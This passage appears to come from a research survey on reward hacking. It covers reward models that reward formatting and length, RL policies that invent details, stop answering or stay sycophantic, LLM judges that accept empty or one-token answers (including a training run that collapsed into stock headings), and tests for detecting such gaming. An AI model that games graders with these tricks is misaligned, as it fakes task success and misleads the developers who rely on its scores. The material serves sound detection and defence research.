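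To find candidate strategies, the team looked for pairs of answers with nearly equal gold scores but very different reward-model scores. A language model described how 228 such pairs differed. Five features appeared mainly in the answers that the reward model scored higher: structured formatting, bulleted key points, concluding summaries, lists of outside resources, and disclaimers. Self-praise was rare, and none of the answers addressed the grader.

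They then extended the formatting test from the first section to eight features: formatting, repeated sentences, restatements of the prompt, template phrases, self-evaluation, concluding summaries, disclaimers and resource lists. They deleted one feature at a time and measured how much the rent fell. (A later section covers this kind of test in general.) The table gives shares of the rent that training added.

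| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Formatting | All eight features | Length | Tokens per answer after training (about 220 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 30% | 22% | 420 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 8% | 12% | 14% | 308 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | At most 4% | 6% | 30% | 847 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | At most 4% | 9% | 22% | 553 |

Formatting accounted for more than a third of the added rent when a Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model. It accounted for very little under the Llama reward model, where resource lists accounted for about 5%. The policy also mattered, since formatting's share was only 8% when a Llama policy trained on the Qwen reward model. In the first row, formatting's share is larger than the combined share of all eight features because shares can be negative. Concluding summaries usually raised the gold score more than the reward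 model's score, so deleting them increased the rent.

Restating the prompt is the closest of the eight to repeating a student's words, but it appeared in only 1.5% of the answers the team tested. The prompts were single requests, not conversations, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much a model can raise its reward by repeating someone. Other researchers do treat repetition as a possible problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for word overlap, along with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

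The deletions barely changed the length of the answers, so the team estimated the effect of length separately. They compared the answers that three runs of the same combination gave to the same prompt at the same stage of training. They measured how much rent increased with length across these answers and multiplied this by how much the answers had lengthened during training. By this estimate, length accounted for 14% to 30% of the added rent, with the highest share where answers nearly quadrupled in length. The estimate is correlational, because longer answers may also differ in other ways, and it overlaps with the effect of formatting.

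Even if we ignore the overlap, the eight features and length together account for only 26% to 52% of the added rent. Some of the rest is probably chance error in the reward models, and some comes from what the answers claim, which no rule for deleting bullet points or summaries can detect.

### Invented details and unanswered questions

The team tested two such strategies directly. In one probe, they asked about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist, such as "the Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest response was to admit being unable to verify the item. In another, they asked 300 ordinary factual questions, both neutrally and with a hint from the user, such as a wrong answer the user thought might be right.

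| Policy | Reward model | Invents details | Leaves neutral questions unanswered | Answers neutral questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained on the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The starting policies already did so in 83% and 95%, so this training mostly reinforced existing behaviour. Training on the Llama reward model changed the policies more. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. This reduced the number of invented details, but it did not make the policies more useful or better at identifying questions they couldn't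 answer correctly. They stopped answering questions that they had previously answered correctly.

The scores partly explain this. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model gave them no advantage when the Qwen policy wrote them, and after training it scored them about half a standard deviation lower. As the first section noted, the Qwen reward model favours confident details, while the Llama reward model favours signs of diligence. Reinforcement learning with each model made the habit it favours more common.

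However, the initial scores don't predict every result. The Llama reward model gave invented details a bonus of up to 0.56 when the Llama policy wrote them, but training that policy on it reduced invention from 95% to 30%. Directions for looking things up may have scored even higher. Developers who measure a reward model's scores for only one habit can therefore miss a different habit that will replace it.

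Training barely changed the frequency of sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the starting policies became much more likely to give it, by 57 and 64 percentage points among responses that chose either the right or the wrong answer. The gold score for these sycophantic responses was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, but the two reward models scored them about the same as the others. Sycophantic answers therefore had high rent but received no more reward than correct ones. Their stable frequency fits the formula for the ideal policy in the first section, where replies with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. Sycophancy might well have spread under a reward model that favoured agreement.

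### Other reward models

Surface strategies also vary among reward models outside this experiment. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model built on Mistral 7B and identified six candidate strategies, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) exaggerated one feature at a time, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and compared the models' preferences with people's. Across the features tested, the preference model disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

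*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that top-ranking reward models, GPT-4 and human evaluators strongly prefer responses with lists, links, bold text or emojis. In its experiments, biasing less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a significant format bias. Because people share the preference, a reward model that favours lists may be reproducing its training labels accurately.

Wang, Du and colleagues also looked for the eight features in Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, three series of larger public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each series includes versions from successive stages of training. Between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and DPO, the share of answers with structured formatting rose by 24 percentage points in Tulu 3, 23 in OLMo 2 and 15 in OLMo 3. It then stayed level through the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program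 could check.

The comparison shows that preference training makes formatting more common in models people use. It doesn't show that the extra formatting is unwanted. It also doesn't show that a reward model caused it, because DPO trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers may have had more headings and lists.

### How far to trust the gold scores

Rent is defined by the gold score, so it is only as meaningful as that score. The gold score comes from two Skywork models, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs in a test set. But they belong to the same series and share a training method, so they may make the same mistakes. The two Gemma judges, which are more independent, agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs.

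*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested both of these Skywork models and three other reward models. For school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded version of that correct answer of about 480 words. An older reward model scored the short correct answer higher than the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually scored the padded correct answer higher. Padding the correct answer made several newer models more likely to score the wrong one higher. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data chosen to remove the usual preference for length.

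If the gold score rates long answers too low, some of the excess reward attributed to length is an error in the gold score. One sign of this is that the shorter answer got the higher gold score in 55.6% of the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models, although the shorter answers may have been better.

All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". A gold score with this bias might overrate confident inventions. In the fabrication probe, though, the gold score rated the starting policies' invented details 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below honest uncertainty, so the bias did not hide the fabrication there.

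The experiment was limited to small models and English prompts, and reinforcement learning used only one reward model from each family. To make the two reward models equally accurate, the team trained the Qwen model on 3,000 comparisons and the Llama model on 20,000. The Qwen model's preference for confident details could therefore come from its smaller training set, or from chance in that training run, and another Qwen reward model might not share it. The experiment is good evidence that equally accurate reward models can teach different habits, but much weaker evidence about what any particular family of models rewards.

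### Does length carry information?

Evidence that reward models favour length goes back at least to *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. On questions from WebGPT, a dataset of long answers rated by people, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for general conversations and 53% for technical questions. The usual objection to treating length as a surface strategy is that longer answers often contain more of what the reader wanted.

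They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated human judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the learned reward model. On the other datasets, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other.

This result is less damning than it may seem, because training for length changed more than the length of the answers. The judges were language models, which may prefer longer text. But when Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though it averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the policy trained for length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy learned to be more descriptive.

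Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue more directly that judges reward information. They separate an answer's desirability, such as its correctness and consistency, from the amount of information it contains. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Pasting the same answer three times or adding broad, unrelated detail made it lose more often than the original, so the judge's preferences evidently did not depend on length alone.

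The experiment tested an automated judge, and a reward model could behave differently. It also doesn't show that readers need all the information the judge rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive, and GPT-4 favors a very long discussion while people prefer the shorter answer. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length lowered their overall accuracy. On prompts where human annotators preferred the longer answer, the models' failure rate more than doubled.

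The Qwen and Llama experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the reward for length is deserved. For the Qwen policies, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 0.10 to 0.12 standard deviations in the reward-model score and about 0.04 in the gold score, so around a third of the reward was deserved by the gold score's measure. For the Llama policies, the reward-model score rose by 0.08 to 0.10 while the gold score fell by 0.03 to 0.05. Wang, Du and colleagues suspect that the Qwen policies were elaborating and the Llama policies were padding. If so, no single correction for length would suit both.

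## Can an answer without content pass an automated judge?

Some automated judges accept answers with no content, such as a single punctuation mark, even when their instructions include the correct answer. Such a judge receives a question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and should output YES if the response matches the reference and NO if it doesn't. In training, a YES gives the policy a reward of 1 and a NO gives it 0.

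Developers use a language model to compare responses with reference answers because simple matching rules reject many correct answers, for instance when the reference is "1/2" and the response is "0.5". But a language model can make more errors than the rules do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites results on the MATH-500 problems in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives (correct answers it rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers it accepted), while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

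### Why a false "correct" costs more in training

Suppose a judge grades ordinary answers perfectly but accepts a lone colon on 90% of questions. If a model under evaluation writes a lone colon once in 10,000 answers, the error raises its measured accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. Suppose the same judge also supplies the reward for training a policy that can solve 20% of its training questions. Real attempts receive an average reward of 0.2, while a lone colon receives 0.9. If the policy writes colons often enough for training to reinforce them, training can push it to write colons instead of attempting the questions.

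Random errors do much less damage than errors triggered by particular content. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, regardless of their content, a correct answer still earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. The policy still learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, a policy trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

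The damage also depends on how many questions the same wrong answer works for. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that when a judge rewards a wrong answer to one question, the policy memorises it for that question alone. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the false-positive rate fixed and found that the policy exploited the error more when more questions shared the same accepted wrong string. An empty answer is an extreme case because a policy can give it to any question.

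### The training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting model surged. The training included a KL penalty, but it was too weak to prevent this.

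The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, its whole response was a two-word heading announcing a thought process. Almost all the other responses were a single sentence offering to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

Runs against a vulnerable judge do not always collapse. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

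### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten inputs, some of them just punctuation or a blank space and the others generic openings of a solution in several languages. They paired each input with about 18,000 questions from five datasets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general science. None of the inputs answers any question, so every YES is a false positive.

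| Judge | Type | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one input on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | General | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | General | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | General | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Specialised | 14.3% | 54.1% |
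| General-Verifier | Specialised | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | Specialised | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B | Retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B | Retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-4o accepted a blank space for 35.9% of the questions, a punctuation mark for up to 24.4% and a generic opening for up to 53.6%. (The paper's text gives up to 35% for punctuation, but in its table that is the rate for the blank space.) The general-purpose judges had been prompted to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

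The specialised judges, trained to check answers, were mostly harder to fool. But their average acceptance rates can be misleading, because a policy in training needs only one input that works. General-Verifier's average was 9.7%, yet it accepted one generic opening for 87% of the competition problems.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this weakness. On 500 real responses, Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88 versus 0.90), even though its false-positive rate on empty answers was more than four times GPT-4o's. Real responses rarely consist of only a heading, so a test set drawn from them gives a judge few chances to make this mistake.

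Larger judges weren't reliably safer either. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suspect that larger models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's response. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. But on one set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge may also need the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

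Asking the judge to reason before answering and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

### A judge retrained on unfinished solutions

To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. For each added example, GPT-4o-mini wrote a solution, and the researchers kept only the first sentence and labelled it NO. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. The smaller one accepted none of the ten inputs on any of the three mathematics datasets. Its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's, with a kappa of 0.90.

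Most of the improvement over the original Qwen model came from training on the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained only on those examples, had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. The added examples lowered the average further to 0.1%, and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Qwen2.5 72B, the judge in the collapsed run, labeled the original examples, so a judge that accepts empty answers can evidently still grade ordinary responses well enough to train a more robust one.

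The researchers kept the ten test inputs out of the training data. They did not train a policy against the retrained judge, and as Gupta and Joshi note, fixed inputs can't show how well a judge will work once a policy adapts to it. A later section considers whether the retrained judge is reliable on new inputs.

### Judges from 2026

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two newer open models as judges on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single symbol as the answer to 84.7% of the problems, but a generic opening for only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, released by the same developer in the same year, accepted none of the 14 test inputs for more than 1.5% of the problems. A search found no comparable rates for closed models released in 2026.

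The rate also seems to depend on the prompt. Leaving the question out of the prompt had nearly eliminated false positives on mathematics for Qwen2.5 72B. Lyu and colleagues left it out for both of these models, and Qwen3.6 still accepted the bare symbol. The older Qwen2.5 7B, also tested without the question, accepted the thought-process heading for 86% of their problems, but for only 12% of the MATH problems when Zhao and colleagues tested it without the question. The two tests used different problems as well as different instructions, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

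### When a policy finds the empty answer

A policy can exploit a judge's weakness only if it sometimes writes the answer that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues combined these two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

If a pattern makes up 1% of responses and passes the judge 80% of the time, then with 256 responses per step, its exposure (the number of responses the judge wrongly rewards per step) is about 2 at the start of training.

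The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Before training, only 19 of its 174,760 responses used any of the 14 patterns, which included empty answers as well as claims and instructions aimed at the judge. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03. The researchers therefore added the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data before the main experiments.

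With the patterns added, exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. It also did not occur in three control runs without the added patterns. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs with exploitation, but the highest acceptance rate in only six of them. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

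Hard problems make exploitation easier because of how this training method compares responses. It scores eight responses to the same problem against one another, and if the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted response gets this advantage:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The advantage is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of the responses and 0.70 when it accepts 64%. An empty answer that passes on a hard problem may be the only response in its group to earn a reward, so it has a much stronger effect on the policy.

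A judge fine-tuned from a DeepSeek model graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original model (97.9% against 93.3%) but was easier to exploit. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed although nobody had added empty answers to its training data. It was a larger model with a different judge and training method, so the results aren't directly comparable. Many ordinary solutions also begin with generic openings, so that policy may only have had to stop writing early.

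### Judges that have no reference answer

Judges that grade open-ended answers, usually without a reference answer for comparison, have also rewarded answers without content. Zhao and colleagues recount that in 2024, researchers got high scores on several automatic leaderboards with systems that gave the same nonsensical answer to every question.

When the answers do have content, it is harder to tell whether a judge is responding to a surface feature. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited sycophancy in eight Gemini models, using 350 prompts that invited flattery, agreement with false claims or help with unethical plans. The main judge was itself one of those eight models, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It rated responses from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more sycophantic ones. Keough then compared length with the sycophancy score in a sample of 1,200 responses:

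| Prompts | Spearman correlation between length and judged sycophancy |
|---|---|
| All seven categories | 0.178 |
| Pressure from a claimed authority | 0.548 |
| Unethical proposals | 0.510 |
| Demands for praise of the user's abilities | −0.163 |

The judge may rate longer responses as more sycophantic because of their length, or longer responses may contain more flattery. If length itself raises the scores, a developer who selects for low sycophancy scores could get shorter responses that flatter just as much.

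Keough argues that the negative correlation is evidence against an effect of length alone, because the most sycophantic responses to demands for praise were short and effusive. This rules out a judge that scores only by length. But a judge could add a little for length in every category and still give its highest scores for responses to demands for praise to short, gushing ones.

The two strongest correlations may have a simpler explanation, since they come from the two categories whose prompts usually asked for something harmful. A model can refuse such a request in a sentence, while complying may take several paragraphs. Length would then correlate with sycophancy even if the judge ignored length and the responses contained no extra praise. The sample also mixed responses written with and without instructions to challenge false claims. Those instructions greatly reduced sycophancy and could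 also have changed response length.

Three other language models scored the same 1,200 responses, and the four judges usually gave the same score. This agreement doesn't rule out a shared preference about length. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together the judges were worth about two independent votes.

The human ratings are too weak to decide between the two explanations. They cover only 73 responses, and the five raters included Keough and three family members. The judge's sycophancy scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the raters' averages. Keough concludes that a study would need to hold length fixed by design to separate the explanations.

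## Which tests reveal that a score is being gamed?

A high score can come from good writing or from a surface strategy, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers use seven kinds of test to tell them apart.

| Test | What goes in | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature baseline | Texts that people have rated | The scorer's agreement with the ratings and the agreement that one feature reaches alone |
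| Probes | Copied, fixed or empty replies, and real replies to the same prompts | Their scores |
| Counterfactual rewrites | A text, and the same text with one feature removed or added | The two scores |
| Matched pairs | Pairs of answers with nearly equal gold scores and very different scores from the scorer | The features of the two answers |
| Optimisation against the scorer | A policy and the scorer | The policy's outputs before and after training or selection |
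| Gold score under pressure | Outputs from successive stages of optimisation | The scorer's score and the gold score at each stage |
| Checks on outputs | Outputs from before and after training | How often a habit appears, such as repeating phrases |

### Four replies to one student

The following exchange is an illustration, with a made-up expert ranking and made-up scores from a learned scorer. A student says, "A bigger bottom number makes the fraction smaller." The teacher could reply in four ways:

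| Teacher's reply | Type | Expert's order | Word overlap | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How would you convince a friend who says 1/8 is more than 1/4? | Probing question | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| A bigger bottom number makes the fraction smaller. Why does that happen? | Copy plus question | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| A bigger bottom number makes the fraction smaller. | Verbatim copy | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Please put your homework in the tray. | Unrelated remark | 4 | 0 | 0.05 |

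The expert ranks the probing question first because it asks the student to defend the idea against a common mistake, though another expert might swap the top two. Word overlap counts only shared words, so adding the question to the copy doesn't change its score, and the probing question scores the same as the homework reminder.

Comparing the verbatim copy with the probing question reveals the gap between the expert's judgment and the automated scores, because the expert ranks the question higher while word overlap and the learned scorer both rank the copy higher. Comparing the copy with the homework reminder would not reveal this gap, because all three rank that pair in the same order.

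### How much agreement does one feature reach?

A single-feature baseline replaces the scorer with a simple rule and measures how well the rule agrees with people's ratings. If the rule does nearly as well as the scorer, the scorer's agreement with people is little evidence that it measures anything more. In the 2021 uptake study, word overlap did nearly as well as the classifier. For reward models, the usual baseline is length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would be right that often.

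In the illustration, the rank correlation between word overlap and the expert's order is exactly zero, or 0.45 if the expert swaps the top two replies. The correlation is higher in real lessons, probably because many replies are bare acknowledgements, which share no words with the student's remark and get low ratings. Teachers who repeat a student's words also often go on to ask a question.

This kind of test has been used in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A classifier should need both sentences. In 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). It was right on 67% of the test examples in SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, where always guessing the most common label gets 34%. The crowdworkers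 who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a classifier that saw the hypothesis but not the premise did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

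Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Developers of an uptake scorer could similarly report its accuracy on exchanges where word overlap doesn't match the experts' judgments.

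A baseline that succeeds with only part of the input shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that the scorer uses it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that such baselines label correctly and edited the context so that the right label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even when the rest of the input strongly suggested the old label.

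A failed baseline doesn't show that the data is free of trivial patterns either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes patterns that are visible only in the full input. In its examples from SNLI, the hypothesis that a boy is crying sometimes follows from the premise and sometimes contradicts it, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label. But in the examples whose premise mentions a camera, the label is always contradiction, presumably because children smile for photographs. Repetition is also visible only in the full input, so a baseline for it has to include the student's words.

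*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model during training to find examples that are easy to label without the premise and give them less weight.

### Scoring a copy, a fixed reply and an empty answer

Probes can test strategies that are rare or absent in rated data. The tester takes a set of prompts and, for each one, scores a copy of the user's message, a fixed reply used for every prompt, an empty answer and several real replies. If a probe scores as high as good replies, its surface feature can earn the score without the intended quality. In the illustration, the copy scores 0.90 and the probing question 0.55. In earlier examples, copied messages outscored human replies on dialogue metrics, and judges accepted lone punctuation marks as correct.

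A test for gaming should compare scores only among responses to the same prompt, because reward models can score responses to a whole set of prompts higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the responses themselves. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 prompts by length and compared the average scores of the responses. All the released reward models gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while people's helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the halves. A fixed reply to a short prompt might therefore outscore a good answer to a long one, even if the reward model ranks responses correctly within each prompt.

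*Poolwise* also uses a fixed reply as a control. The reward model scores one response under its own prompt and under prompts for three related tasks. The score should be highest under the response's own prompt, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. With real responses, it happened 94% to 97% of the time. When the same fixed reply replaced every response, five models fell to chance, but two still gave the highest score under the original prompt 43% and 47% of the time. Those two models' apparent matching therefore came partly from the prompt, regardless of the response.

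Testers probed automated essay scorers long before chatbots existed. In 2001, researchers at the Educational Testing Service invited writing experts to trick its e-rater system, and one expert got a top mark by repeating a few paragraphs over and over. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. A commercial scorer gave its essays high marks.

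*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, which uses three kinds of behavioural test. Some are simple cases that any competent model should get right, some change the input in ways that should not affect the output, and some change it in ways that should move the output in a known direction. For an uptake scorer, correcting a typo should barely change the score, and replacing a question about the student's idea with a homework reminder should lower it.

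*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to metrics for programs that simulate users. It pairs each control conversation with a deliberately damaged version, then measures the metric's sensitivity and filtering. Sensitivity is whether the metric scores the damaged version lower than its own control. Filtering is whether the metric separates damaged conversations from controls when they are all in one large pool.

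A scorer can do well on the sensitivity test and badly on the filtering test. Suppose a copy always scores 0.05 lower than the reply it replaces, but scores vary by 0.5 between conversations for unrelated reasons. The scorer would rank the copy lower in every pair, yet many copies would still be among the highest-scoring replies in the pool. Developers who use scores to select training data therefore need the filtering test as well.

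A high score on a probe doesn't show that a policy would ever produce that text, or which part of it earned the score. A low score shows only that the strategy failed in the form tested.

### Removing or adding one feature

A counterfactual rewrite can show which part of a text the score depends on. The tester removes or adds one feature, leaves everything else alone and scores the text again. Continuing the illustration:

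| Starting reply | Change | Before | After | What an expert would expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy plus question | Delete the question | 0.94 | 0.90 | A large fall |
| Copy plus question | Delete the copied sentence | 0.94 | 0.50 | A small fall |
| Unrelated remark | Add the copied sentence | 0.05 | 0.85 | A small rise |

The copied sentence adds 0.44 points to one reply and 0.80 to another, while the question adds 0.04. This is a fault in the scorer because the expert values the question more than the copied sentence. The scores alone would not prove a fault, because repetition can be useful.

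*DynaCF* (2026) applies the method to pairs of answers from preference data. It rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while keeping the relevant content, and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. It then calculates:

margin before = R(chosen) − R(rejected)

margin after = R(rewritten chosen) − R(rejected)

margin change = |margin before − margin after|

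R is the reward model's score. If the margin after the rewrite is negative, the preference has flipped. In the illustration, the copy plus question beats the probing question by 0.94 − 0.55 = 0.39. Without the copied sentence, it loses by 0.05, a change of 0.44, so the copied sentence decided the comparison.

RM-Bench, a public benchmark for reward models, builds rewrites into its test set. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet explain, it includes a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine pairings. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as a reward model on ordinary preference data and got these results:

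| Style of the two answers | Correct answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Richer style on the correct answer | 87.6% |
| Same style | 70.6% |
| Richer style on the incorrect answer | 42.4% |

Without the middle row, the 42.4% could mean that the questions were too hard. But the model often identified the correct answer when the styles matched, and it did worse than guessing when style favored the wrong answer.

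Even a trivial edit can serve as a test. Deriu and colleagues describe a 2019 test of ADEM, an early learned metric for dialogue, in which removing the punctuation from replies changed their scores, raising them in 64% of cases.

### When a rewrite changes more than the feature

A rewrite can give a false alarm if it changes something else that affects the score. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews and a feature that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening of each review, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points.

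Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changes the rewritten review back so that it starts with a vowel again, and the researchers compare the two rewrites:

effect of the feature = R(text rewritten back) − R(rewritten text)

Both versions now have correct spelling. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimate is zero, which is correct. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

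The method provably works on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature being tested. A rewriter that also corrects typos can meet both assumptions. Testing the effect of a copied sentence is harder, because deleting it always shortens the reply and restoring it always lengthens the reply, so a second rewrite can't separate the effect of repetition from that of length. The tester could instead replace the copied sentence with a neutral one of the same length.

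The direction of the rewrite also matters because, as Reber and colleagues note, removing a feature from texts that have it can change the score by a different amount than adding it to texts that don't. This was true of the copied sentence in the illustration. A tester who wants to know what a policy would gain by adopting a strategy should add it to replies that lack it.

Reber and colleagues used double rewrites to measure how length affects the scores of several leading reward models. The effects were much smaller than a plain comparison of longer and shorter answers suggested. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from using plain comparisons, because longer answers also differ from shorter ones in other ways.

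A rewrite can also remove real quality along with the feature. In the illustration, deleting the copied sentence leaves "Why does that happen?" If the rest of the class didn't hear the student, they no longer know what "that" refers to. A lower score is then justified, and treating the drop as a sign of gaming would be a false alarm, even if the deletion changed nothing else in the text.

People need to judge the same pairs as the models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs for every feature it tested, and compared the majority with the models' preferences. Models favoured structured answers, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, but people favoured them too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. For vague answers and needless jargon, they disagreed on more than half.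 Without the human judgements, a developer could have mistaken the preference for structure for an extreme bias and spent the most effort correcting it.

*RewardExplainer* keeps a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model disagreed with a clear human preference on the original pair and the counterfactual test works in both directions. This prevents many false alarms, but it will miss a strategy that fools both people and the reward model.

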